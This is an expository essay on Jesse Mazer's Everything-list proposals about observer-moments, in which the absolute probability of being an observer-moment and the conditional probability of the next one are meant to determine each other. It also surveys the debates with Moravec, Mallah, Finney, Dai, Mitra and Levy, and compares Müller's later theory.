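# Jesse Mazer on observer-moments and measure

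## The mailing list and the problem of measure

Jesse Mazer contributed to the Everything list, an email discussion group whose members took seriously the idea that everything possible exists. In posts from 2001 to 2007, he argued that a theory of everything should deal with observer-moments, which are single moments of someone's experience, rather than universes. He proposed two probabilities, one of being a given observer-moment and one of experiencing a given observer-moment next, and hoped that each would determine the other. He called the idea vague and his "pet theory", and never developed it into a finished theory, so it is best taken as a conjecture.

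The hypothesis that list members shared came in several versions. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, proposed that every mathematical structure free of contradiction also exists physically. Some are complex enough to contain "self-aware substructures", in effect observers, who take their surroundings for a real physical world. The proposal is attractive because nobody has to explain why space has three dimensions and not seventeen, since both kinds of space exist and observers find themselves where observers can live. Other members preferred computer programs to mathematical structures. Hal Finney's version was that all strings of bits exist timelessly, that some of them specify programs, and that some of those programs would create universes with people like us. Brent Meeker (2005), in *RE: FW: Everything Physical is Based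 on Consciousness*, asked in what sense a program exists without physical tokens.

Tegmark's theory makes only probabilistic predictions. Observers should expect the most generic observations compatible with their own existence, but "generic" has no meaning without a rule for how much each structure counts. Tegmark remarked in a parenthesis that this takes "some form of measure". Mazer's work on the list is largely about what that measure should be.

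### Terms

A measure assigns weights to a set of possibilities, and these weights serve as probabilities. The simplest kind gives each possibility the same weight, such as one sixth for each face of a fair die. Infinite sets are harder because counting no longer determines the weights. Half of the whole numbers seem to be even, but listing them with two odd numbers for every even one reduces the even share to a third.

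The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Observation Selection Theory*, defines an observer-moment as a brief time-segment of an observer, such as the second in which someone hears a kettle click off and remembers filling it. The term caused trouble on the list, and George Levy (2005), in *What is an observer moment?*, proposed separating physical observer-moments from psychological ones. A physical observer-moment is an observer's quantum state with all the histories consistent with it. A psychological one is a set of states that the observer could not tell apart by any subjective test. Levy held that, from the psychological point of view, more physical copies add nothing to the measure. Mazer used the term for an experience, but he thought that repeating the physical process behind an experience made that experience more probable.

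The self-sampling assumption is the rule that one should reason as if one were a random member of some class of observers. Bostrom's example for the observer-moment version is Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer ever to exist, who spends two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2 and retains no memories. Dividing his life into five-minute moments puts 24 of the 36 in Room 1, so at any point he should assign a probability of 2/3 to being there. Ten-minute moments give the same probability.

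List members disagreed about which class to draw from. Under the absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA), one reasons as if the current observer-moment were a random draw from all observer-moments, weighted by absolute probability. If ants have experiences, being a human rather than an ant then needs some explanation. Under the relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA), one reasons as if the next observer-moment were a random draw from the possible successors of the current one. A human who has just thrown a die can then ask about the chance of seeing a six without considering ants.

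The universal distribution is a measure that gives more weight to outputs that shorter computer programs can produce. If a universal computer, which can run any program, receives random bits as input, a particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. A million zeros in a row get far more weight than a typical record of a million coin tosses, because a very short program can print the zeros, but no program much shorter than the coin-toss record can print it. Finney later used this measure for the probability of being a given observer-moment.

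### White rabbits

If everything possible exists, then there are worlds that match ours exactly up to this second and in which gravity fails in the next. Their inhabitants have the same memories and physics textbooks as we do, and they cannot tell from their evidence so far which kind of world they live in. There are also many more ways for a world to break the laws of nature than to follow them. If twenty bits describe the next second and the laws permit only one setting of them, then counting every setting equally makes the chance of a lawful second about one in a million. Since we keep observing lawful seconds, anyone who believes that everything possible exists needs a measure that makes such breakdowns improbable.

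Members of the list called such a breakdown a "white rabbit". In *Global measure and "one structure, one vote"*, Mazer (2001) guessed that the name came from *Alice in Wonderland*, though he noted that white is a fairly common colour for rabbits. Bruno Marchal, a list member whose thesis tried to derive physics from the assumption that we are machines, confirmed the guess.

### The exchange with Hans Moravec

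Mazer came to the measure problem through the question of consciousness. On 15 January 2001, a list member signing as Hal pointed out that the all-universe model seems to assume that consciousness is real, since its adherents predict what observers will see by asking which universes contain observers. Two days later, James Higgo (2001) replied in *Re: Is consciousness real?* that neither time nor a flow of related thoughts in time exists, and that all that exists of a person is the present thought.

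By the end of the month Mazer had his own thread, in which he distinguished three views of consciousness: that it is not real, that it is real only moment by moment, and that it is real and continuous. Higgo's position is close to the second. Mazer (January 2001) explained in *Re: 3 possible views of "consciousness"* that if consciousness is not real, attributing it to a machine is an aesthetic decision, and not even an omniscient God could say whether the attribution was true.

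The roboticist Hans Moravec defended something very like that. In *Interpretations, subjectivity* (Moravec 1999), he told the list that subjectivity is an attribution, like beauty or value. *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes* (Moravec 1999) starts with an experimenter who builds an artificial mind in a virtual world, both running on one computer, and a box that translates the computer's states so that he can talk to the mind. The experimenter dies on the way home, and the box is destroyed with him. Moravec thought that the mind still exists, because it interprets itself as a mind. But if an interpretation can count with nobody outside to make it, then every interpretation that contains a self-aware observer also counts, whatever object is being interpreted. In the 2001 thread, Moravec called a rock "a perfectly good implementation of any self-contained computation".

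Mazer objected that this leaves nothing to keep the world orderly. In some possible interpretations, the law of gravity is about to lapse for one person only, and in his reply of 30 January 2001 Mazer asked whether he could become Superman by adopting one of them. He thought his experiences were in some sense imposed on him from outside. His question was whether reality has an objective structure, such as a measure over possible worlds or experiences, beyond the fact that all possibilities exist.

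Moravec had the beginnings of an answer. In his 1999 post, he claimed that we are most likely to find ourselves in universes that need the least initial information. But "most likely" presupposes a weighting that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, which is what Mazer was asking for.

They also argued about whether a lookup table could be conscious if it paired every possible input with the reply a simulated person would give. Moravec saw no reason to deny that it could. He argued that a program optimiser might convert a mind into such a table by degrees, and that it would be arbitrary to say consciousness survives level 20 of the optimisation but vanishes at level 21. In his post of 5 February 2001, Mazer answered that the only way to build the table is to run the simulation through all the inputs and record what it does, which makes the table an archive of recordings, no more conscious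 than a videotape. He thought that consciousness depends on causal structure, which the simulation has but the table lacks.

Mazer held that each new run of a simulation adds to the probability of the corresponding experience, while replaying a recording adds nothing. It follows that lawful experiences are probable if lawful physical systems are common in the multiverse. This argument has two gaps. Mazer admitted that he had no precise definition of causal structure, so he could not tell Moravec where the boundary lay. Calling lawful systems common in the multiverse also requires a weighting, and Mazer said one might need a measure on all possible laws of physics, though he was not sure. Neither gap affects his Superman objection, which requires only that there be some fact about which experiences are likely.

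Mazer hoped that the theory of consciousness would supply the weighting. He imagined a universe with 999 minds of insect-level complexity and one human-level mind. If every mind counts equally, the probability of being the human is 1/1000, but Mazer thought a proper theory might make it much greater. In a footnote to *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom similarly wonders whether clearer or more intense observer-moments should get a higher sampling density. Across all possible minds, there might be only one self-consistent way to assign the probabilities, just as a large set of simultaneous equations may have only one solution. This is the first statement of the pet theory in the exchange, and it has no equations yet.

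Mazer argued that we could expect a single theory of consciousness even if the laws of physics differ from world to world, because arithmetic does not differ and, as far as he could see, neither would information theory. He hoped that a theory of consciousness would likewise follow from a few basic principles. Marchal (2001), replying in the same thread, agreed emphatically and offered his own work on what machines can prove about themselves as the beginnings of such a theory.

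### "One structure, one vote"

On 14 March 2001 Mazer put the problem to the whole list. Many theories of everything, he wrote, rest on the unstated assumption that each structure counts equally. On Tegmark's approach, if one structure contains 10 observers and another contains 100, an observer is ten times as likely to be in the larger population. This reasoning assumes that the realm of mathematical forms holds exactly one copy of each structure. Someone who reasons about the average Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, likewise assumes that all the machines have equal weight, though one could just as well weight them by complexity.

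The trouble is that a measure threatens to undo the point of the exercise. "Everything exists" was attractive because it disposed of the question why these laws of physics and not others. Once there has to be a measure, one can ask why this measure and not another, and the arbitrariness is back. Mazer called this the central problem in devising a good theory of everything, and listed four possible answers:

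1. There is no global measure. Mazer attributed this to Higgo and possibly to Moravec, and thought that Higgo had been honest about the price, which is that one cannot speak of the probability of any future event at all.
2. Each distinct structure gets one vote, as Tegmark seemed to assume.
3. Some more basic assumptions leave only one measure consistent with them.
4. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch, already provides a measure on computations. One could work backwards from it and see whether it is elegant enough to justify.

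Mazer favoured finding assumptions that leave only one consistent measure. He had "a rough idea" that a formalised version of anthropic reasoning (reasoning from the fact that one is an observer) might supply the constraints. Of the four answers, only this one would remove the arbitrariness and keep the predictions, provided that the basic assumptions are less arbitrary than the measure they replace. Mazer had not yet said what those assumptions were.

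Michiel de Jong replied the same day with a fifth option. Even if there is no global measure, he argued, one can predict as if there were, because the universal distribution approximates any candidate measure to within a constant factor. This guarantee is only a lower bound. If a program of k bits computes some measure, the universal distribution gives every string at least roughly 2⁻ᵏ times the weight that measure gives it. Mazer quickly objected with the example of a measure that puts all its weight on a single string. The universal distribution gives that string some weight but spreads the rest over others, so the two lead to quite different predictions until the observer has seen enough of the string. De Jong conceded that this was a big problem and added that the guarantee covers such a measure only if the string is computable.

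The restriction to computable things also has a drawback. Wei Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, later imagined aliens who sell sealed boxes that solve the halting problem. These boxes can tell whether any given program ever stops, which no program can do in general. Scientists who tested a box in every way they could and found no errors would presumably start to believe that it worked. The universal distribution gives such a box zero probability, and no amount of evidence can raise that probability.

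Mazer compared the universal distribution to renormalization in quantum field theory, which is useful for calculation but unlikely to be the basis of a final theory. De Jong accepted this and switched to the view that there is no global measure. Hal Ruhl had argued in the same thread for an "Everything" that contains no information at all, and de Jong reasoned that singling out one measure would break that rule. He wanted to apply equal votes to observations instead, since an observation has only two outcomes, yes or no. Taken literally, this is worse than the problem it replaces, because it puts the chance that gravity still works at the next check at one half. The chance that it works at twenty checks in a row is then about one in a million again.

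Russell Standish had a better way of doing without a global measure. He thought the right question was which universe an observer is most likely to see, given which observer it already is. In his scheme, descriptions are strings of bits with equal weight, and the observer groups together those that mean the same thing to it. If the first three bits determine what the observer sees, all strings that begin with those bits belong to the same class, which makes up one eighth of the total. If it takes ten bits, the class makes up only 1/1,024. Simpler worlds therefore have larger classes, and if the observer interprets strings as a universal computer does, the result is the universal distribution. Standish suggested that whether there is also a global measure might matter no more than how many angels can dance on a pin.

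Mazer granted that a measure relative to the observer could deal with white rabbits and allow predictions. But he argued that it could not explain why he was this type of observer and not another, and that there would still have to be a single rule for which observers use which measure. Standish offered no such rule. He said that any way of grouping descriptions would do, even one that produced Mazer's lopsided measure, which makes the lawfulness of the world depend on how the observer happens to read it.

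Marchal took a position between the two. He told Mazer that only a relative measure is necessary, but that it needs a global definition. He recalled that the list had already argued at length over absolute and relative measures, with Standish, Levy and himself on the relative side, and he suspected that there might be an interplay between the two kinds of measure. According to Marchal, Jacques Mallah thought the distinction mattered little, because an absolute measure yields relative ones by ordinary conditional probability. This works for a die, where the chance of a six given an even throw is one third, because a single throw can be both even and a six. But two observer-moments are separate possibilities, and a probability for each does not settle which of them follows the other.

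## The probability of being a given observer-moment

Six months later, in an argument with Jacques Mallah, Mazer explained what he meant by a global measure. In *Conditional probability & continuity of consciousness*, Mazer (2001) held that it is a matter of fact which observer-moment he is. The absolute probability of an observer-moment x, written p(x), is the chance of being x, not the number of physical copies of x. The two could differ enormously. If one counts every computation in the universe, the vast majority are processes like the random collisions of gas molecules in a nebula, so anyone using the count needs a further principle to explain why they are having a human experience. Mazer wanted the measure itself to explain this.

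Mazer acknowledged that this definition requires first-person facts in addition to third-person ones. A full physical description of the world could list every observer-moment and every copy of it and still leave out which one is mine.

Mallah did not want to posit such facts. He described self-sampling as a guessing procedure that one adopts because it makes the largest fraction of its users guess right. One uses a uniform prior over observer-moments because it has that property. He told Mazer that there was no "soul-hopping in that reasoning".

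### Two batches of humans

Mazer replied with an example in which he belongs to one of two batches of humans, one with 950 members and the other with 50. A coin toss decided which batch was all male and which was all female. An outsider puts the chance that the large batch is male at 50%, but Mazer can see that he is male. He had a 95% chance of being male if the large batch is male and a 5% chance if it isn't, and the two cases were equally likely beforehand, so he can be 95% confident that the large batch is male.

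Mallah's rule gives the same answer without any random draw. If all 1,000 people guess that their own sex fills the large batch, 950 of them are right, whichever way the coin landed.

Mazer then replaces the women with marble statues or bodies without brains. Nobody can find himself to be a statue, so a conscious observer would be male whichever way the coin fell. His sex is no longer evidence about the coin, so his confidence drops back to 50%. The example works only if the women are the statues in both cases. If the small batch were statues regardless of sex, a conscious man could be certain that the large batch was male.

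Mazer took this as evidence that self-sampling has no purely third-person reading, since the right answer depends on who is conscious. But Mallah's fraction also excludes the statues, because they make no guesses. The remaining guessers are either all right or all wrong, depending on a fair coin. The two readings differ only for beings that guess without being conscious. For example, if the women were unconscious robots with a guessing program, Mallah's rule would apparently count them and Mazer's would not.

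Mazer also pointed out that the reasoning can mislead if one applies it to somebody else's position. If Adam and Eve had assumed they were typical humans, they would have concluded that few people would come after them. Mallah can accept this, because a rule that gives most of its users the right answer can still badly mislead a few.

### Weighting minds by complexity

Mazer thought, as he had in the exchange with Moravec, that consciousness should count by degrees. He was almost certain that other mammals and birds have experiences, and the animals that have ever lived probably far outnumber the humans. Yet he didn't think it was just luck that he belonged to what is probably the most intelligent species in the planet's history. He therefore suggested a weighted self-sampling assumption, in which the weight of an observer-moment depends in some way on the complexity of the consciousness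 involved. He offered this as a solution to Bostrom's problem of the reference class, the class from which one should regard oneself as a random draw. The class can include everything, even statues and gas clouds, because such things would get little or no weight.

Mazer hoped that the whole global measure would turn out to be a weighting of this kind. He thought Tegmark's theory repeated the old division between mind and body, because it puts a physical measure on structures and then adds anthropic reasoning. He conceded that the measure could not depend on complexity alone. Someone who sees a white rabbit may be having just as complex an experience as someone who doesn't, so complexity would not explain why the world is lawful.

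The step from statues to birds is weaker than it looks. A statue gets no weight because it has no experience. By Mazer's own account birds do have experiences, however dim, so this reason doesn't apply to them even in part. Something else has to make a bird's experience less probable, and the evidence Mazer offers is that he is human.

Suppose there are a million animal observer-moments for every human one. With equal weights, the chance of being human is about one in a million. If each human moment gets a million times the weight, the chance is about one half, so being human favours these weights over equal ones by roughly 500,000 to one. Restricting the class to beings who can ask the question raises the chance to one, which fits the evidence better still. Mallah's rule already has this effect, because birds don't follow guessing procedures. Mazer's evidence is a reason not to count all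 animals equally, but it gives no reason to prefer gradual weights to a sharp cut-off.

A better argument for gradual weights is that removing neurons one by one from a human brain eventually leaves something with no experience, and it would be odd if losing one particular neuron took the weight from full to zero. This supports some gradual decline near the bottom of the scale, though the decline need not extend up to birds.

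There is also no obvious reason why weights that rise with complexity should stop rising at human beings. If the multiverse contains minds far more complex than ours, Mazer's reasoning suggests that we should be surprised not to be among them. He would have to say that such minds are rare enough to cancel their extra weight, or that the weights level off.

### Copying and branching

If absolute probability is not a count of copies, it is unclear how an additional copy affects it. Mazer told Moravec in 2001 that each new run of a simulation makes the corresponding experience more probable. In April 2005, Finney wrote that copying a mind within a single universe doubles its measure, while quantum branching does not change it.

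Mazer questioned the idea that copying an observer doubles its measure, asking, "Doubles its measure relative to who?" If someone copies Mazer but not his friend, it makes sense to say that Mazer's measure has doubled relative to his friend's. But if someone copies the entire planet, the relative measure of any two people on it stays the same. Mazer wasn't sure whether observer-moments after the copying would still have more measure than those before it, and thought this depended on one's theory of measure.

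Finney applied the universal distribution to both splitting and copying. After a split on a coin toss, specifying one branch takes an extra bit to record how the coin fell, so each branch has half the original measure and the total is unchanged. If somebody builds a duplicate in a deterministic universe, specifying a copy takes no extra bit, so each copy keeps the full measure and the total doubles. Finney thought our descendants were unlikely to have to deal with the copying of whole planets or galaxies.

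The underlying disagreement was that Finney derived the measure of observer-moments from the measure of universes, while Mazer leaned towards a theory stated only in terms of observer-moments and their measure. In such a theory, the appearance of a physical universe follows from which observer-moments have more measure. Counting physical copies therefore can't settle the measure, because the copies are part of the appearance that the measure has to explain. Mazer admitted that he would need a more developed theory to say whether copying differs from branching. The following month Finney pointed out the difficulty with any such approach, which is that observer-moments alone don't seem to give any grounds for estimating measure in advance, whereas worlds provide something to calculate with.

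### Finney's rival theory

That July, Finney (2005) set out his own position in *UD + ASSA*, combining the universal distribution with the absolute self-sampling assumption. In his theory, only information objects exist, including integers, programs, universes, observers and observer-moments. Each has a measure, and even exact copies count. Finney suspected that observer-moments like ours get most of their measure from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that picks the observer out of it. Both parts can be fairly short, while a program that produced a human experience directly would have to contain every detail of it.

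To connect measure with experience, Finney adopted the principle "You are more likely to be a high measure information object." He saw that this seems to allow you to be a table, or the number 3. The number 3 is a strong candidate because the universal distribution favours simple objects, whereas Mazer's weights favour complex minds. Finney therefore compared only objects similar to us in nature and complexity. This brings back the reference class, which Mazer's weights would have made unnecessary, and the question of where to draw its boundary.

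The theories also differ on animals. Finney (2005) predicted in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* that conscious animals should not vastly outnumber humans. Mazer believed that they do, and changed the weights to fit. Evidence that most mammals and birds are conscious would therefore count against Finney's theory but not against Mazer's. This gives Mazer's theory little support, because he never specified the weights and could adjust them to fit almost any number of conscious animals.

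Finney acknowledged problems with his theory. Nobody can compute the universal distribution exactly, though one can approximate it. It also depends on the choice of universal computer, so heads might be more probable than tails on one machine and less probable on another. Finney hoped that some machine would eventually prove to be the obvious standard, but admitted this sounded unlikely.

The many-worlds interpretation raises another problem, which Finney credited to Wei Dai. A universe that splits at every quantum event is so large that only an enormous program could locate one observer in it, so such a universe contributes essentially nothing to that observer's measure. Finney thought the more attractive solution was to suppose that most of our measure comes from universes that don't branch. But their randomness would have to come from a short pseudo-random program, so everything that happens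 in them would be predetermined. He found it ironic that a multiverse theory might disprove many worlds.

### Moscow and Washington

In his 2001 post Mazer had also asked whether copies that don't exist yet could affect absolute probability now. He started from an example of Bruno Marchal's, in which a machine duplicates a person, and one twin finds himself in Moscow and the other in Washington. Mazer added a US presidential election a year later. Someone then makes 1,000 duplicates of the Washington twin if a Democrat wins, or of the Moscow twin if a Republican wins. Afterwards, 1,000 out of 1,001 descendants of the original person remember arriving in the duplicated twin's city.

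Mazer thought that this might affect the original person's chance of finding himself in one city or the other. Suppose his chance of finding himself in each city equals that city's eventual share of his descendants. His chance of finding himself in Washington is then 1,000/1,001 if a Democrat is going to win and 1/1,001 if a Republican is. Seeing Washington therefore multiplies the odds of a Democratic victory by 1,000. If the parties were otherwise equally likely to win, he can be 99.9% sure that the Democrat will win. Even if the polls give the Democrat only a 10% chance, he should be about 99% sure. The twin in Moscow can argue in the same way for a Republican victory.

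One of the twins is certain to be wrong. Mazer noted that the prophecy would be useless to everyone else, because an outsider who hears both predictions can't tell which twin has the lower measure. If the twins discussed it by telephone, they would agree about the polls and the copying plan, but each would conclude that the other was the improbable one.

Mallah's rule helps to show what the prediction depends on. Only one of the two people who guess during that first year is right, which is no better than tossing a coin, but 1,000 of the 1,001 people who later remember guessing remember a correct guess. The twins' confidence is therefore justified only if next year's copies add weight to this year's observer-moments. Mazer was prepared to accept that, and suggested calculating an observer-moment's absolute probability by something like a sum over all its possible future histories. He saw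 that the calculation is circular, because the moments in those histories also need absolute probabilities, but he hoped it would have only one solution.

### Levy's objection

George Levy thought there was no need for an absolute distribution. In a 2004 exchange with Mazer, he compared one to an absolute frame of reference in space. He said the ASSA requires the extra assumption that an objective reality exists. Mazer answered that anyone who believes in an objective truth about conditional probabilities is assuming an objective reality too. He said a truly subjective approach would be one like Dai's, in which observers can make whatever assumptions about probabilities they like. Levy rejected Dai's approach as well, but he questioned whether truth has to be objective. He thought a reality could emerge from observer states alone, and that the existence of the observer was the only assumption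 anyone had to make.

Mazer's reply works against a critic who accepts objective conditional probabilities but objects to absolute ones for being objective. It doesn't show that absolute probabilities are needed. Relativity has objective facts, such as the interval between two events, without an absolute frame of reference. Levy's comparison therefore raises the question of what absolute probabilities explain that conditional ones don't. Mazer would answer that they explain why he is a human and not some other animal. Some list members thought this was not a proper question because, as Mazer summarised their view, "if 'I' were someone else, 'I' wouldn't be me!"

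Levy's other argument is less troublesome. There are so many observer-moments that the absolute probability of any one is infinitesimal, and he thought this probability was meaningful only if normalised, which makes it conditional. But the chance that a dart hits any exact point on a board is zero, and it still makes sense to say it is twice as likely to land in one region as in another.

### Dai's die

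Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, attacked the usefulness of these probabilities with a thought experiment. A mad scientist has destroyed a prisoner's brain by scanning it and now runs him as a computer simulation. The scientist throws a fair ten-sided die and, if it lands on 0, makes 90 additional copies of the prisoner. The prisoner then has to guess whether the die landed on 0, and if he is right, the scientist will support his family. The simulations are identical and deterministic, so every copy gives the same answer.

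Of every ten universes, the one where the die landed on 0 has 91 prisoners, and the other nine have one each. The ASSA therefore gives a probability of 0.91 for 0, because 91 of the 100 prisoners are in that universe. Yet the prisoner should answer that the die did not land on 0, because that answer gets his family supported in nine universes instead of one. Dai concluded that we should consider the measure of the outcomes we care about and ignore the probability of being in one place or another. He thought the ASSA seems natural to us only because nobody has been able to copy minds. Without copying, the measure of an observer-moment is proportional to the measure of the outcomes that depend on its decisions, so the two methods agree.

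Stathis Papaioannou, another list member, replied that the case depends on copying the prisoner but not his family. The answer would change if the scientist copied them all together or gave each prisoner a selfish reward. With a selfish reward, guessing 0 rewards 91 prisoners and guessing against 0 rewards nine. Finney objected that if the copies had a few days to diverge, a prisoner would find it compelling to think he was in the larger group, but would still ignore this when choosing for his family's sake. He concluded that the experiment doesn't show the probability to be wrong. Dai answered that there is no point in calculating the probability if we end up ignoring it.

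Finney is right that the prisoner can consistently believe in the 0.91 and bet against it, as long as he remembers that 91 prisoners share a single payment. Dividing 0.91 by 91 gives 0.01, against 0.09 for the other answer, which is the same nine-to-one ratio that Dai gets. But this calculation multiplies by 91 and then divides by 91, which rather supports Dai's complaint. Dai's method, however, is about what to choose. If the scientist is about to show him the die, the prisoner may also want to know what to expect, and this was the kind of question that interested Mazer.

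Dai's arithmetic is also a problem for Mazer's statue example. If both results of the coin toss happen, each in half of the multiverse, then 950 conscious men live in one half and 50 in the other. A man who treats himself as a random draw from all of them should again be 95% confident that the large batch is male, even though all the women are marble statues. Mazer's figure of 50% depends on the coin landing only one way. In a theory where everything possible happens, the inference that he thought had failed may be valid.

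Later in the thread Pete Carlton complained that asking why you were born when you were is like asking why twelve is twelve. Mazer replied that self-sampling only means reasoning as if you were a random draw, and doesn't require that anyone assigned you a life at random. He quoted a case from the philosopher John Leslie that resembles his own, with a batch of three people of one sex and a batch of five thousand of the other. If everyone bets that the large batch is of their own sex, three people lose and five thousand win. This defence is much closer to Mallah's reading than to what Mazer had said in 2001, though he may just have been explaining the standard assumption.

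Papaioannou answered with a case in which Leslie's reasoning goes wrong. God tells you that he multiplies your measure by a million during every other minute, but not whether he does so in the odd or the even minutes. At three minutes past the hour, you conclude that it is almost certainly the odd ones, since a million versions of you will be right for every one that is wrong. A minute later, the same reasoning favours the even ones. Nobody in Leslie's example belongs to both batches, but here you live through both kinds of minute and end up contradicting yourself. The reasoning treats each moment as a separate draw, even though one moment leads to the next.

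### Müller's theory

The physicist Markus Müller's later paper *Law without law* (2019) also starts from observers but deals only with what they will see next. Müller represents an observer's state, including all memories and current observations, as a finite string of bits, and he doesn't assume an external world. An observer in state x has some objective chance P(y|x) of being in state y next, which depends only on x. The chances come from a version of the universal distribution, so a future state is more likely the more simply it can be described given the present one. Müller proves that it will then appear to observers as if there were an external world with simple, probabilistic laws. Mazer had wanted the physical universe to emerge in roughly this way, but he had no derivation.

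Müller does use an unconditional probability P(x), but only as a step in the mathematics. It is the probability that a string begins with x, not the chance of being x instead of someone else. In the version he works out, observers learn one bit at a time and never forget anything, so each state contains the one before it. If a string begins with 10 with probability 0.20 and with 101 with probability 0.15, an observer in state 10 has a 75% chance of learning a 1 next. Müller calls these postulates "deficient" because real observers forget. In the slides for his talk *Algorithmic idealism*, he promises a different version, the "Parfit graph model", for 2026 or 2027, but gives no details.

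Müller also responds differently to the problem that worried Finney, that the distribution depends on the choice of computer. He lets the choice be arbitrary, provided that one sticks to it, and counts a result as a prediction of the theory only if it is the same for every choice.

The number of copies plays no fundamental part in Müller's theory. *Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller, 2026) applies this to Boltzmann brains, brains that form by chance from random fluctuations. Some cosmological models predict huge numbers of them, and someone who reasons as a random member of all observers with experiences like their own may have to conclude that they are probably a Boltzmann brain. Müller holds that you should never bet on being one, however many there are. His theory takes the observer's current state as given, so it also assigns no probability to having been a bird instead of a human.

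## The probability of the next observer-moment

Mazer's second probability is the conditional probability T(y,x), the chance that observer-moment x comes next given that observer-moment y is happening now. In August 2001, Mallah told him there was no room for it.

Mallah argued that the probability that an observation has characteristic A, given that it has characteristic B, is p(A|B) = M(A and B)/M(B), where M is the absolute measure. In his example, B is "I think I'm Bob" and A is "I think I'm in the USA at 12:00 today". If Bob's observations make up 1% of the total, and a quarter of his include thinking he's in the USA at noon, the probability is 25%. Mallah had given the same formula in 1999 as part of the definition of the ASSA. He said an opponent could call the ASSA false but couldn't deny that its probabilities work this way.

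Mazer answered with two examples in *Conditional probability & continuity of consciousness*. In the first, a survey gives the share of people over five feet tall and the share who weigh more than 150 pounds. These figures don't determine how many of the tall people are heavy, so M(A and B) is a further fact. Mallah could accept this, because his measure covers whole observations with all their characteristics.

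The second, stronger example is a set of lakes connected by channels, with water flowing between them at constant rates and the amount in each lake staying the same. The volumes give the chance that a randomly chosen molecule is in a particular lake, but they don't determine where it will go next, which depends on the channels. Similarly, succession is a relation between two observer-moments, not a property of either one. Mazer suggested that a theory might need one measure on single observer-moments and another on ordered pairs, or perhaps on longer chains.

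Mallah could still deny that there is any fact about where an experience flows. He and Mazer had discussed a machine that makes one copy of a person in heaven and one in hell. Mazer said he would step into it in suspense, expecting torture or bliss with equal probability. Mallah replied that this depends on the definition of "you", and that Mazer would presumably care about both copies. Mazer didn't think he could save himself from hell by deciding that only the copy in heaven counts as him. Mallah's view doesn't imply that he could, since the copy in hell suffers under any definition. They disagreed about whether a person who knows that both copies will exist has anything left to be in suspense about.

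### How each probability depends on the other

In February 2004, Mazer explained how the two probabilities might be connected. The chance that an observer-moment comes next depends partly on how similar it is to the current one and partly on its own absolute probability. He was unlikely to find himself as George W. Bush in the White House a moment later, because Bush's memories and personality were so different from his own. A conversation with an intelligent white rabbit might fit his memories and personality quite well, but he thought such experiences had a low absolute probability.

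In turn, an observer-moment has a high absolute probability if many other probable observer-moments are strongly linked to it, as a likely next experience or a likely past one. Mazer based this partly on the Moscow and Washington case, in which later copies make the twin they descend from more probable.

Mazer compared the scheme to Google's page ranking, where a page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. A page's rank reflects how much time a reader who clicked on links at random would spend there. Google starts with existing links, but in Mazer's version the strength of a link also depends on the rank of the page it leads to, so neither the links nor the ranks can be calculated first. He hoped the two sets of equations together would have exactly one solution.

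Mazer didn't know how to quantify similarity or combine it with absolute probability, and he left both questions to a future theory of consciousness. Eric Hawthorne suggested that two states are more alike the more information their fully compressed descriptions share. In reply, Saibal Mitra pointed to work by the physicist Ariel Caticha, who derived a law of change from a criterion for telling a system's states apart. Neither suggestion gave a formula for observer-moments.

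### Stationarity

Three days after explaining the proposal, Mazer added a test for the absolute and conditional probabilities. Picking an observer-moment at random using the absolute probabilities, and then picking a successor for it using the conditional ones, should give the same chance of ending up with a given observer-moment x as picking x directly.

The chance of picking y first and x second is p(y)T(y,x). Adding this up over every possible y gives the total chance of ending at x, so the test requires, for every x:

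p(x) = Σ_y p(y)T(y,x)

Absolute probabilities that satisfy this condition are stationary. Mazer required it because his current observer-moment was also the next one from the point of view of the moment before. If the two views gave different probabilities, he would have no grounds for choosing between them. He compared the condition to equilibrium in statistical mechanics, where individual systems keep changing but the probability of each state stays the same.

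In June 2005, Mazer used another water analogy, this time with tanks that pump into one another. The amount in a tank stands for an observer-moment's absolute probability, and the rates of pumping stand for the conditional probabilities. Suppose tank A holds 100 litres, tank B holds 200, and each pumps 20 litres a minute into the other, so both levels stay constant. A molecule in A has a 20% chance of moving to B in the next minute, and a molecule in B has a 10% chance of moving to A.

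In most arrangements of tanks, the levels would change. Mazer thought this made no sense for the multiverse, because the probability of being a given observer-moment would then rise or fall over time, which would require a universal clock.

If 20% of the water in tank A moves to B and 10% of the water in B moves to A, the flows balance only when B holds twice as much as A. The conditional probabilities therefore determine the absolute ones, which are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. The same is true of any finite system in which every observer-moment can eventually lead to every other. But if the tanks form two groups with no pipe between them, the flows don't determine how much water each group holds.

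Infinite systems can also lack a solution. In an endless chain where each moment leads only to the next, stationarity makes all the probabilities equal, and infinitely many equal numbers can't add up to one. A multiverse that contains every possible experience may well be infinite, so Mazer can't assume a solution exists.

The absolute probabilities don't fix the conditional ones. If both pumps run at 40 litres a minute instead of 20, the levels stay the same but the chances of moving double. Mazer made this point to Mitra in 2004 with three observer-moments. There are nine conditional probabilities, but those leading out of each moment must add up to one, which leaves six unknowns. Stationarity gives three equations, but one is redundant, because if no water escapes and two tanks stay level, the third must as well. Four unknowns therefore remain free, so Mazer needed similarity to settle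 them.

### Mitra's alternative

Mitra didn't see why the scheme needed a theory of consciousness, and he wanted to derive everything from the absolute measure. In his version, a state S contains everything the observer knows, including the observations he remembers making. The probability that an observer in S will be in S′ an hour later is P(S′)/P(S), where S′ includes the memory of having been in S. If P(S) is 0.02 and the state of remembering S and seeing a coin land heads has probability 0.01, the chance of heads is one half.

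Mazer objected that this rule isn't stationary. With three observer-moments, the flow from any y into A would be P(y) × P(A)/P(y), which is P(A). The three flows add up to 3P(A), but the total should be P(A). Mazer wrote the fractions the wrong way round, but Mitra corrected them and agreed that the rule doesn't work in general. Mitra also withdrew his earlier claim that the absolute measure completely fixes the relative one, and limited the rule to cases where S′ is consistent with only one earlier state, because anything else involves amnesia.

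With that restriction there is only one flow into S′, and it has the right size. Müller later used the same ratio, but his P(x) includes everything that may follow x, while Mitra's P(S) is only the probability of being in S. If P(S) is 0.01 and the successors of S in each later hour also total 0.01, the probabilities add up to more than one after about 100 hours. Mitra's rule therefore can't hold forever with ordinary probabilities, though Mitra expected it to fail in some cases, such as when an observer might not survive.

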